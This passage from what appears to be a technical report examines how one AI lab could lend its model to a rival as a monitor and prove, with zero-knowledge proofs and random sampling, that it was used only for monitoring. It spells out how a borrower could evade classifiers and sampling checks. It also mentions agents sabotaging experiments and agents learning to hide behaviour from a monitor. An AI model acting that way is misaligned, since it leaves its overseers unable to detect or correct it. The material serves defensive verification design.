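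Signatures offer limited protection because the borrower owns the platform and can sign anything if it holds the key. Secure hardware could keep the key from the borrower's staff, but they would still decide what the agents work on. If they told an agent to write two training plans and compare them, the transcript would be genuine and would contain both plans. Signatures make misuse slower and more awkward, because every disguised question requires an agent run, but they cannot show why the agent did the work.

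A cap on volume is the easiest rule to prove, because the proof only has to show that the log has no more than an agreed number of entries. The cap limits the harm misuse can do but doesn't identify misuse. A borrower could use 1% of the million daily exchanges for research, or 10,000 questions a day, and stay under the cap. The cap also has to grow with the number of agents. If it is set per agent, the borrower has to prove how many agents it has, which it wants to hide.

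Together, these restrictions give the owner a statement that a program can check, namely that the lent model returned at most a million one-bit verdicts, under the agreed prompt, on distinct signed transcripts. This is considerably weaker than proving that the model was used only for monitoring, but it excludes most open-ended work.

### A classifier for every exchange

The laboratories could also try to judge purpose directly. A *classifier* is a model that sorts exchanges into allowed and forbidden. An *inspector agent* is a more elaborate classifier that can examine evidence in several steps and give reasons. Q would run one of these on each logged exchange, and the borrower would have to prove that it ran, so the proof would require more computation.

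The classifier has to judge what the lent model added. Looking for AI research as a topic would be useless, because the borrower's agents do AI research and nearly every transcript is about it. The classifier should pass an answer such as "the agent copied credentials" and fail one such as "the learning rate is too high."

Classifying large numbers of transcripts is feasible. Anthropic (2026) measured how people use Claude by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether the use was personal, educational or for work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives the sample as one million conversations from the Claude.ai website and one million transcripts from programs that call the model directly. This sample equals two days of the example borrower's traffic. But telling work from education is a much coarser task than telling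 monitoring from debugging. The study also estimated averages, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, while a permitted-use rule has to be applied correctly to individual exchanges.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes three systems that come closer to what an owner needs. Anthropic's Clio analyses the content of customers' use of Claude and shows staff only high-level summaries. It catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic does not let its outputs trigger automatic enforcement. The outputs of a classifier inside Q would trigger enforcement automatically, because one wrong answer would make the proof fail.

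In a second system, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer discloses at most two bits, which would suit a borrower worried about exposing its transcripts, but the design relies on enclaves to keep the files private. The third system is an inspector agent that Hausenloy and Li built from Claude. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, it used measurements such as power draw, memory use and temperature to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model and to classify models by size. The inspector can be scored on those tasks because they have definite answers. A classifier of purposes would be harder to score, since the correct label depends on what the borrower meant to do with the model's answer.

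The same draft warns that simple pattern recognition and keyword matching can fail when someone is trying to fool them, and it lists the robustness and precision of better classifiers as open research questions. According to the draft, a classifier can be imperfect but needs a good enough chance of detecting misuse and a low rate of false alarms.

### What a 1% error rate does to a million reviews

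If a classifier wrongly rejects 1% of honest exchanges, 1 million reviews a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, a day's alarms would take about 1,670 hours, the work of more than 200 full-time reviewers.

Reviewers would struggle to find real misuse among 10,000 false alarms a day. If the borrower slips in 100 research questions a day and the classifier catches 90, fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,090 alarms is genuine. Cutting false alarms to ten a day would require a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 honest exchanges.

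Anthropic filters its own alarms through several stages of automatic review. Raj reports that its system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of the most serious to humans. If the rate of one or two flags per 1,000 applies to the same transcripts, the system processes 50 to 100 million a week. That is 7 to 14 times the volume in the running example, although laboratories may divide their agents' work into transcripts differently.

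A second classifier could re-examine the 10,000 alarms in the same way. If it were also wrong 1% of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, only 100 false alarms would remain. But the studies of correlated errors found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, so the real number would probably be higher. Neither side would accept the other's staff for the final check, so a third party would have to do it.

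False alarms also change what the borrower can prove. The original claim requires Q(aᵢ, bᵢ) = 1 for every entry. With a 1% error rate, the chance that a million honest entries all pass is 0.99^1,000,000, which is effectively zero. The claim would have to be that no more than K entries fail. Honest use would produce about 10,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 100, so an honest borrower would almost never exceed a K of 10,400.

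A dishonest borrower could exploit that allowance. It knows Q, so it can adjust its honest transcripts, for example by changing their format, until almost none of them fails. That leaves nearly all of the 10,400 allowed failures for research questions. If the classifier misses a tenth of such questions, the borrower could ask about 11,500 a day and still produce a valid proof.

The borrower could also reword a forbidden question until a version passes the classifier. If the classifier catches each version with 99% probability, independently of the others, a borrower that tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and one that tries 300 has a 95% chance. It can run these tests privately and send only the successful version to the lent model. If the classifier is itself a copy of the owner's model, the tests are runs of the lent model and belong in the usage log,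 but the owner then depends even more on the log being complete.

Checking old records with new software makes cheating harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends it because a cheat would have to anticipate which tricks future software will miss. The borrower has already committed to the log and cannot change it, so the owner could ask next year for a proof under a better classifier. But the borrower has to be able to refuse some requests, because a classifier that rejects any transcript mentioning a particular training method would let the owner find out whether the borrower uses that method. Any new version of the classifier Q could reveal something about the borrower's private records, so both sides need to approve it.

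### Why no perfect test exists for arbitrary programs

If the borrower may run any software it likes, no program can tell monitoring from research work without ever making errors. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

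The proof shows that a perfect test would solve a problem that no program can solve. Suppose a test T could always tell whether a program does AI research, and let R be a program that does. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then, if P finishes, runs R. The new program does AI research if P finishes, but if P runs forever, it never reaches R and does nothing. Applying T to the new program would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so T cannot exist.

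The theorem would apply if the borrower could wrap the lent model in any scaffold, or if Q had to predict what the code in a transcript would do when run. The restricted format avoids this. If every input has at most 40,000 tokens and the model takes a fixed number of steps to return one bit, every run finishes and the number of possible exchanges is finite, so a perfect test could exist as a table with the right answer for each exchange. The circuits used in proofs impose such limits anyway.

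Nobody could write the table, however, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power of 200,000 possible inputs of the maximum length. The restricted format removes the theorem's obstacle, but in practice the laboratories would still rely on a classifier that makes mistakes.

Even with unlimited computing power, no rule can detect a purpose that leaves no trace in the exchange. Suppose the borrower submits a transcript on Tuesday because it fears sabotage, and an identical one on Wednesday because a training run failed and it wants to know why. The verdict is the same both times, so Q, which is a function of the input and output, must also return the same answer.

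### When a review is also research

Reviewing a research agent's work for sabotage often helps the research too. Suppose an agent's code contains an error that quietly ruins an experiment. The error might be an honest mistake or an attempt to sabotage the developer. A monitor that looks for sabotage often cannot tell which, so it has to flag the error either way. The borrower then fixes the bug, and its research goes faster.

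The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produces more code, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A lab in that position would gain a great deal from a competitor's model that reads everything its agents write, even if it used the model exactly as agreed.

The output limit reduces this benefit. A written explanation might contain the corrected code, while the borrower learns only from a flag that something in 10,000 tokens is worth checking. The laboratories could go further and limit flags to actions that are dangerous regardless of the quality of the research, such as copying credentials, contacting outside servers or switching off a monitor. The model would then find few ordinary bugs, but it would also miss an agent that sabotages experiments by writing subtly wrong code. An owner that allows checks for this kind of sabotage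 will therefore also give a competitor some help with debugging.

Work on the monitor itself is another borderline case. The borrower might ask the lent model to suggest a better monitoring prompt or to invent test cases for it. This serves safety, but it is also AI research. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. A model that can do that could also help a rival with other research. The fixed prompt excludes work on the monitor by default, but an owner that wants to help with it could do so under a separate agreement, perhaps on its own servers.

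### What the borrower does with a verdict

The proofs described so far cover only what happens until the lent model returns its verdict. The borrower can then store the verdict and use it for something else, and neither the log nor the proof would show this.

The borrower might use the verdicts as training labels. If it submitted a million transcripts a day, it would have 30 million labelled examples in a month. It could train its own monitor on them and eventually stop borrowing the rival's model. This is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. If each verdict came with a 500-token explanation, the borrower would also collect 15 billion tokens of the rival's reasoning in a month, enough to teach a model much more than how to flag transcripts. IFP recommends that Congress and several American agencies help companies counter distillation by adversaries.

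The borrower could also use the verdicts as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One bit per attempt is enough. If the borrower disguised attempts at research problems as ordinary transcripts and used 5% of its exchanges for them, a frontier model would be grading 50,000 attempts a day. A cap of 2,000 flags would make the grades less informative, but the borrower could still use the flags to pick out the best 2,000 attempts.

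If the borrower penalises its agents whenever the lent monitor flags them, the agents might learn to hide the behaviour from that monitor instead of giving it up, which would make the monitor less useful. This could happen even if the borrower only wants to make its agents safer, which might seem a legitimate reason to train on verdicts. The permitted-use rule can't settle whether the borrower may train on verdicts at all, so the two laboratories need to settle this in their contract.

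Proving compliance with a ban would be far harder than proving anything about the log, because the borrower would have to show that no verdict had entered the data for any of its training runs. Schemes for proving that a laboratory trained a model on permitted data could cover the runs it declares, but the owner would also need evidence that there were no undeclared runs. Training data is also among the things the borrower most wants to keep secret.

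The laboratories can instead reduce what the borrower learns from the verdicts. A neutral host could keep the verdicts and send the borrower only a weekly list of the 50 most serious cases, the number that Anthropic passes to human reviewers. Picking 50 transcripts out of 7 million conveys at most about 115 bytes of information, which would be of little use for training. But a weekly list comes too late to stop an agent during an attack. Anthropic also runs a monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out, and Raj reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A borrower that wants this protection must receive some verdicts within seconds, and it can also use those to train its agents.

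## Measured costs of proving a model's output

Two of the four parts of the borrower's claim concern ordinary computation: the weights match the owner's commitment, and the model with those weights produced the logged outputs. Several systems can prove both. Most were designed for a customer who buys answers over the internet and suspects that the provider is running a cheaper model. Their benchmarks still give a good idea of the *overhead*, the compute needed to prove a computation divided by the compute needed to run it. The fastest systems now have an overhead somewhere between 40 and 95.

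### Committing to the weights and moving to whole numbers

The prover first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code and commits to the result with a Merkle tree. The code lengthens the data so that changing one weight changes a large share of the entries around it, which lets the verifier catch a substitution by opening a few entries at random. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the company MoonMath.ai. Its error-correcting code doubles the length of the data, its verifier makes 153 random queries, and the opened data makes up more than half of each proof.

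Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Proof systems need whole numbers in a finite field, so the prover scales and rounds the weights and every intermediate value, a step called *quantisation*. Sable uses 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 as inputs to its matrix products and computes modulo the prime 2,130,706,433.

Every number in the computation must stay below the prime. With the prime 11 from the earlier example, 18 and 7 have the same remainder, so they count as the same number in a proof. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 530 million, which is still below Sable's prime. Solberg works out a similar bound for every step of the model.

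### A sumcheck by hand

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms.

Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) by the weights (2, 1, 5, 4), and the prover claims that the total is 35. The arithmetic here is modulo 101. Number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits x and y. These formulas reproduce the two lists:

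a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

w(x, y) = 2 + 3x − y

At position 10, for example, x = 1 and y = 0, so the input is 3 and the weight is 5. The formulas also accept values other than 0 and 1, and the check depends on this.

In the first round, the prover adds up over y only and sends the resulting formula in x:

g(x) = a(x, 0)w(x, 0) + a(x, 1)w(x, 1) = 4 + 15x + 12x²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 31 = 35. It then picks a random value for x, say 3, and computes g(3) = 157, which is 56 modulo 101. The prover must then show that the sum with x fixed at 3 is 56.

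In the second round, the prover sends a formula in y:

h(y) = a(3, y)w(3, y) = (7 + y)(11 − y) = 77 + 4y − y²

The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 77 + 80 = 157, which again leaves a remainder of 56. It picks y = 5 and finds h(5) = 72. It now only has to check that a(3, 5) × w(3, 5) = 72. The commitment to the weights gives w(3, 5) = 6 and the inputs give a(3, 5) = 12, so the product is 72.

Suppose the prover claims 36. The true g doesn't add up to 36, so the prover has to send a false formula, perhaps 4 + 16x + 12x². This passes the first check, because 4 + 32 = 36. But at x = 3 it gives 59 modulo 101, while the true formula gives 56, so the prover now has a new false claim to defend. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two of the 101 possible points, so the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101 per round, or about 4% over both rounds. Sable draws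 its random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴, which makes the chance negligible.

A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds instead of two, so the verifier's work grows far more slowly than the sum. One sumcheck can also cover a whole matrix product Y = XW. The verifier picks a random point (r, c), and the prover shows that

Ỹ(r, c) = Σₖ X̃(r, k) W̃(k, c),

where the tilde marks a matrix extended by a formula like the ones above. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ at a random point.

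*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a related shortcut that combines the matrix entries with powers of a random number. For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, this cuts the number of equations from the order of anb to the order of an + nb. If both matrices are 1,000 × 1,000, the number falls from about a billion to 2 million.

Each sumcheck ends with one claim about the layer's weights and one about its inputs. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. A layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier checks the claim about the inputs with another sumcheck one layer down, and so on back to the tokens of the prompt. In practice, the prover derives the random choices by hashing everything it has produced so far (the Fiat–Shamir heuristic) instead of receiving them from the verifier, so the whole proof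 is a single message.

### Lookup tables for everything else

Between matrix products, a model applies functions such as exponentials, which would take many additions and multiplications to imitate. The prover and verifier instead agree on a table that lists every allowed input and its output, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

A *lookup argument* can do this for billions of pairs at once. It first merges each pair into a single number. Suppose the merged table contains 1, 3 and 8, and the computation used 3 twice and 8 once. Then, for any Z,

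1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 8) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 8).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry, with the number of times that entry was used as the numerator. If the prover had used a 4, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4) with no matching term on the right, so the two sides would differ at almost any random Z.

Lookups also enforce rounding. To round 37 to the nearest multiple of 8, which is 5 × 8, the prover supplies the 5 and uses a lookup in a table of eight numbers to show that 37 + 4 − 5 × 8 = 1 lies between 0 and 7. Every rounding in the model needs a check like this. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model. It splits them into 103 batches because the counts on the right are remainders too, so if the number of times a value appeared equaled the prime, its count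 would be zero.

### From image classifiers to FlashProve

Early systems proved the outputs of small networks. According to Solberg, zkCNN applied sumcheck to image-recognition networks in 2021. Later projects translated models into general-purpose proof circuits. In 2024, zkLLM combined sumcheck with lookups for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to produce a proof for 2,048 tokens, after a one-time 986 seconds to commit to the model.

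Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, argue that these earlier systems were incomplete because zkLLM concentrated on particular components and its successor zkGPT covered only a single token. DeepProve proves every token of a reply by checking the finished sequence, which takes less computation than reproducing a server's token-by-token generation inside the proof. On one setup it proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and spreading the work over several machines raised the maximum to 1,855 tokens a minute.

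Other groups have tried to make proofs work for more kinds of models. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide a model into reusable operators, each with its own proof, so that developers can assemble a proof for a new architecture from existing parts. They report that their proofs are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier end-to-end systems. Wang translated DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, into a provable form. The method cuts the model's matrices into small pieces and merges the pieces' proofs, so the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

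Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. That model is a *mixture of experts*, which means each token passes through only part of the network, in this case about 17 billion of 400 billion parameters. On one Nvidia H100 chip with 24 processor cores, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second. According to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

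Attestable, a start-up, has published figures in the same range for a 31-billion-parameter model. As of August 2026, the company's posts reported 53 tokens a second on a 16,000-token sequence, labelled "alpha results", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. By then the company had not named its proof system or released what outsiders would need to repeat the test, so its figures are unverified claims.

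| System | Date | Model (parameters) | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hidden from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama-2 (13 billion) | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | – | – | Weights |
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama-2 (7 billion) | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Weights |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million) | – | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Zero-knowledge proof |
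| Attestable (company's claims) | August 2026 | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One H100 | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.2 to 0.6 s | Zero-knowledge proof |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, about 17 billion active) | One H100, 24 processor cores | 223 s for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per prompt | 17 to 21 s | Weights |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s | Nothing |
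| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | 346 MiB | 40 s | Nothing |

The figures for the smaller zkLLM model come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which ran it for comparison with its own method.

The rows are easier to compare by proving time per parameter per token. Solberg calculates this as 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve (counting active parameters only) and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable on the model in the table. Proving has become about 50 times faster in two years, though part of the gain comes from newer chips. Solberg's comparison favours his own system in places, but he also reports unfavourable results, such as Sable being 6 to 11 times slower than FlashProve on a mixture of experts.

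The overhead of proving a model's output, relative to running the model, depends heavily on the baseline. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72× across all runs and about 94× at the heaviest load, compared with the same model on well-optimised serving software. Sable's is between 41× and 50× compared with its own serving software, but about 90× compared with a faster commercial-grade set-up for the same 4,096 tokens. Older ratios deserve even more caution. noze found a paper that put the overhead at around 1,000×, although the two timings printed just before that figure give 75×.

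### One token, with the prompt in plain view

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. It shows that the token in the reply is the committed model's most likely next token after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. The default would be inadequate for a customer buying a long answer, but it suits a monitor much better because a verdict of "clear" or "flag" can be one token. Always taking the most likely token also removes the randomness that a dishonest borrower could otherwise choose to its advantage.

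These systems protect the model's weights, but the borrower of a monitor needs to hide the prompt, which contains its agents' transcript. FlashProve hides the weights from the verifier, who must have the prompt to check the proof. It does not hide the architecture, and Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might leak something about the weights, but neither limitation matters much when the verifier is the model's owner.

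The statement set out earlier would fix this, because it keeps the transcript in the private witness. The prover would then have to show, inside the proof, that the transcript hashes to the logged value, which should add little proving time. In Solberg's tests, proving one step of a common hash function takes less than 3 microseconds. A 10,000-token transcript is about 40 kilobytes and needs about 660 steps, so hashing it would add about 2 milliseconds to a proof that takes minutes.

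Sable would need a further change, because it is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few values from inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the weights. A proof covering several prompts also reveals those prompts to everyone who checks it. The usual remedy is to add random masks to the prover's messages. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds such masks to proof systems of Sable's general type and makes proving only about 3% slower. If that figure holds for a language model, secrecy would account for very little of the overhead.

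FlashProve has such masks, but each proof uses up some of them. Its commitment to the weights lasts for 688,127 batches of 24 prompts, or about 16.5 million prompts, after which the prover needs another 39 minutes to make a new one. At a million prompts a day, it would need a new commitment about every 16 days.

### The integer model is a different model

The results of floating-point arithmetic depend on the order of the operations. If a chip kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order of the operations can vary, which causes the rounding differences described earlier.

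FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving a version of the model that uses only integers, with every rounding fixed in advance. This version sometimes gives different answers from the original. Solberg compared Sable's version with the original 16-bit model on passages from Wikipedia, and the most likely next token was the same 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's integer model differed from its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

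Ordinary prose often has several plausible next words, so these figures probably overstate how often a monitor's verdict would change. MMLU is closer to a monitor's task because it is a multiple-choice exam with single-letter answers. The integer version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% on it, compared with 83.2% for the original. Two other models lost 1.4 and 1.6 points. The loss comes mostly from questions that the original answered with low confidence, and a monitor is likely to have low confidence on the transcripts that matter.

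The borrower would do better to run the integer model itself, as Solberg proposes, than to run the ordinary model and then prove the integer version's verdicts. Song objects that, with the second approach, an honest provider could not produce a proof whenever the two versions disagreed. If they disagreed on only 1% of transcripts, the borrower would have 10,000 unprovable verdicts a day. If the borrower runs the integer model, the owner would have to test that version as a monitor before lending it. Solberg's serving software generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when handling 32 requests together, but it is 2.7 times slower at reading prompts, which is almost all that a monitor does.

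Greater precision is possible but makes proving slower. Sable rounds to 8 bits in the *attention* step, where the model compares each token with earlier ones, and this rounding causes about a third of the loss on Qwen2.5. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits there would multiply the proving time by 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 for 16,384.

Proofs about the floating-point model itself may be possible. Song's system accepts results within set error limits, with the loose default thresholds described earlier. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can predict and reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. This removes ambiguity about the right answer, which makes re-running a computation a much more useful check. A proof would still have to cover every rounding, and nobody has measured how much computation that would take for a large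 model.

### Errors in the proof software

A programming mistake can make a theoretically sound proof system accept false statements. Such a mistake is hard to notice because honest proofs still pass. Other mistakes make honest proofs fail, which people notice quickly, or leave private data unmasked, which they may never notice.

Testing catches some of these mistakes. Solberg's tests alter each message of a valid proof in turn and check that the verifier rejects the result. They also include proofs made with the wrong weights, proofs whose tokens do not follow from the committed randomness, and forgeries aimed at particular bounds. The verifier rejected all of them, but tests can only cover mistakes that somebody thought of.

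FlashProve goes further by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs line by line. Help Net Security reports that the team used it to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. That verifier is slow, so FlashProve has a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two gave the same result on every test proof, but no theorem covers the C++ verifier. Two laboratories in a serious dispute could settle it by running the Lean verifier.

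Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions people wrote, but not that those definitions mean what readers think they mean, so someone has to check them by hand. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. VEIL rests on thirty pages of arguments that had not been peer reviewed. Dalal had Claude formalise the main theorems in Lean, and he regards the result as strong evidence that they follow from their assumptions but no substitute for a thorough review.

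The remaining risk in FlashProve falls mainly on the borrower, because the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake in that program can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so the owner is safe from it. But the program also generates the masks that hide private data, and a proof with faulty masks could pass every check while revealing part of a transcript. The borrower would be trusting software from a company that might be its competitor. According to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*, Anthropic says that its model Claude produced the system's improvements. The code is open source, so a borrower can at least audit it, and skipping the audit would be unwise.

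### The bill for a million transcripts a day

The example borrower's agents produce 10 billion tokens of transcripts a day. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second per chip, proving all of them would occupy a little over 1,000 H100 chips around the clock, compared with 14 or 15 to run the model. A frontier laboratory could afford that. But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, a tenth of an average transcript, and splitting transcripts to fit would prevent the monitor from detecting anything that develops over more than 1,024 tokens.

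The owner would also have to handle 188 terabytes of proofs a day, assuming ten million proofs of 18.8 megabytes each. Checking them at 21 seconds each would need about 2,400 processor cores. If Attestable's claimed checking times are right, checking its proofs for a million whole transcripts would need fewer than ten cores.

Proving time grows faster than the length of the input, because attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,024 tokens requires about 525,000 comparisons, while a text 16 times as long, at 16,384 tokens, requires 134 million, or 256 times as many. Solberg found that a single sequence of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four sequences of 4,096. A sequence of 32,000 tokens did not fit in the memory of his 96-gigabyte chip, so Sable cannot yet handle the borrower's longest transcripts, which are 40,000 tokens long.

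Solberg puts the price of a 16,384-token proof at 28 cents. At that rate, proving 10 billion tokens a day would cost about $170,000 a day, or $62 million a year, and would need about 2,800 chips. These figures are for a 32-billion-parameter model. A frontier model may be many times larger, and the proving cost grows roughly in proportion to the parameters each token uses.

The figures so far cover only the lent model. If the permitted-use rule includes a classifier, the proof would also have to cover that second model reading the same 10,000 tokens. A classifier as large as the monitor would roughly double the computation, while one with 3 billion parameters would add about a tenth to the computation needed for Solberg's 32-billion-parameter model. Format rules add almost nothing by comparison, since checking that a verdict is one bit or that a prompt begins with the agreed text takes a handful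 of equations.

Nobody yet runs such proofs as a routine service for a frontier model. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports no current plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory. The overhead is reason enough not to deploy it. Anthropic uses at least 6% of its computing power for safety monitoring, and because a proof takes 72 times as much computing as the work it covers, proving all of that monitoring would take more than four times the computing power the company has. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only some of a model's layers, and a borrower could also prove only some of its transcripts. Proving about one transcript in 72 would take as much computing as the monitoring itself.

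## Proving a random sample of the log

The borrower can avoid most of the proving work by proving only some of its log entries, as long as it does not choose which ones. It first commits to the day's million entries with one Merkle root. The owner then picks entries at random, and the borrower must prove that each one passes the permitted-use rule and that the lent model gave the logged output. When it commits, the borrower cannot know which entries the owner will pick, so every forbidden use in the log risks detection.

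### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose the owner checks each entry with probability f. A single forbidden use escapes with probability 1 − f. If the log contains k forbidden uses and the checks are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − f)^k, so the owner catches at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the owner checks a random 1% of log entries, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 forbidden uses and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. If it checks a fraction f of entries, the chance of missing all k forbidden uses is (1 − f)^k, which is close to e^(−fk) when f is small. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f forbidden uses.

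*Seal, Then Sample* gives the exact formula for an owner who draws a fixed number of entries without repeats. With M entries, b of them bad and s drawn, the chance of missing every bad one is C(M − b, s) / C(M, s), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For a log of a million entries, the two formulas give practically the same answer.

If the owner always checks the same share of the log, the borrower's overall risk of being caught depends on the total number of forbidden uses. A borrower that spreads 3,000 forbidden uses over a year runs the same risk as one that makes them all in a day.

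### One chip's worth of proofs

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second. At that speed, one chip proves 9.5 million tokens a day, which covers about 950 of the example borrower's transcripts, or one in about 1,050. The borrower would have to make roughly 3,150 forbidden uses before the owner had a 95% chance of catching at least one. With twice as many chips, it would take about half as many uses.

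| Chips producing proofs | Entries proved a day | Share of the log | Forbidden uses for a 50% chance of detection | Forbidden uses for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | One in 1,050 | 730 | 3,150 |
| 10 | 9,500 | One in 105 | 73 | 315 |
| 100 | 95,000 | One in 10.5 | 7 | 30 |

These numbers are calculated, not measured, and assume that FlashProve would be as fast on 10,000 tokens as on 1,024, the longest input it accepts. It would probably be slower. Solberg estimates that attention makes up about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens, and its share shrinks with shorter inputs. If the same proportions held for FlashProve, its speed at 10,000 tokens would be about a third lower, and a 95% chance would take about 4,800 forbidden uses. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable claims 77 tokens a second on four sequences of 4,000 tokens but 53 on one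 sequence of 16,000. Sable's measured times, on a different model, suggest a little over 40 tokens a second at 10,000 tokens, which would put the number of forbidden uses near 8,000.

Sampling also requires the borrower to be able to prove any entry the owner might pick. If transcripts above some length don't fit in the prover's memory, a dishonest borrower will put its forbidden questions in those. The example borrower's longest transcripts are too long for any of the three systems to prove, so the two laboratories would have to agree on a shorter maximum length.

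The borrower can still prove that every entry follows the format rules, since checking them takes almost no work beyond hashing the transcripts. At the speed Solberg measured, hashing a million transcripts inside a proof would take a little over half an hour a day on one chip. The borrower then needs to sample only the steps that take much more computation, which are running the lent model and any classifier in the permitted-use rule.

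### Who draws the sample

If the borrower derived the sample by hashing its own commitments, as in a single-message proof, it could keep changing the random number in one entry and recomputing the root until the root selected a sample with no forbidden uses. Cryptographers call this *grinding*. With 3,150 forbidden uses and one chip's worth of proofs, one root in 20 selects such a sample, so the borrower would need about 20 attempts.

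*Seal, Then Sample* tested the attack on its own system with GPT-2, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a borrower who would otherwise almost certainly be caught for 20,000 forbidden uses could find a safe root in a couple of hours on a few hundred processor cores.

The remedy is to take the randomness from outside the borrower after it has committed to the log. *Seal, Then Sample* proposes using either a fresh random number from the auditor or a public source of randomness, with the round fixed in advance. The borrower may submit only one root per day, since with ten it could wait for the random number and then submit the one that gave the most favorable sample. Refusing to prove a selected entry has to count against the borrower, because otherwise it would refuse to prove the bad ones. A public source also stops the owner from steering the sample toward entries it is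 curious about.

Song shows how much larger a sample has to be if the prover can grind, or retry until the sample misses its cheating. At his default limit of one half, each sampled step misses a cheat half the time, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A prover that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts therefore has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. His default of 315 samples is 105 in each of three categories. In a second mode, where the random seed comes from outside, 153 samples are enough, although that mode also accepts a higher risk of error.

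### When honest entries fail too

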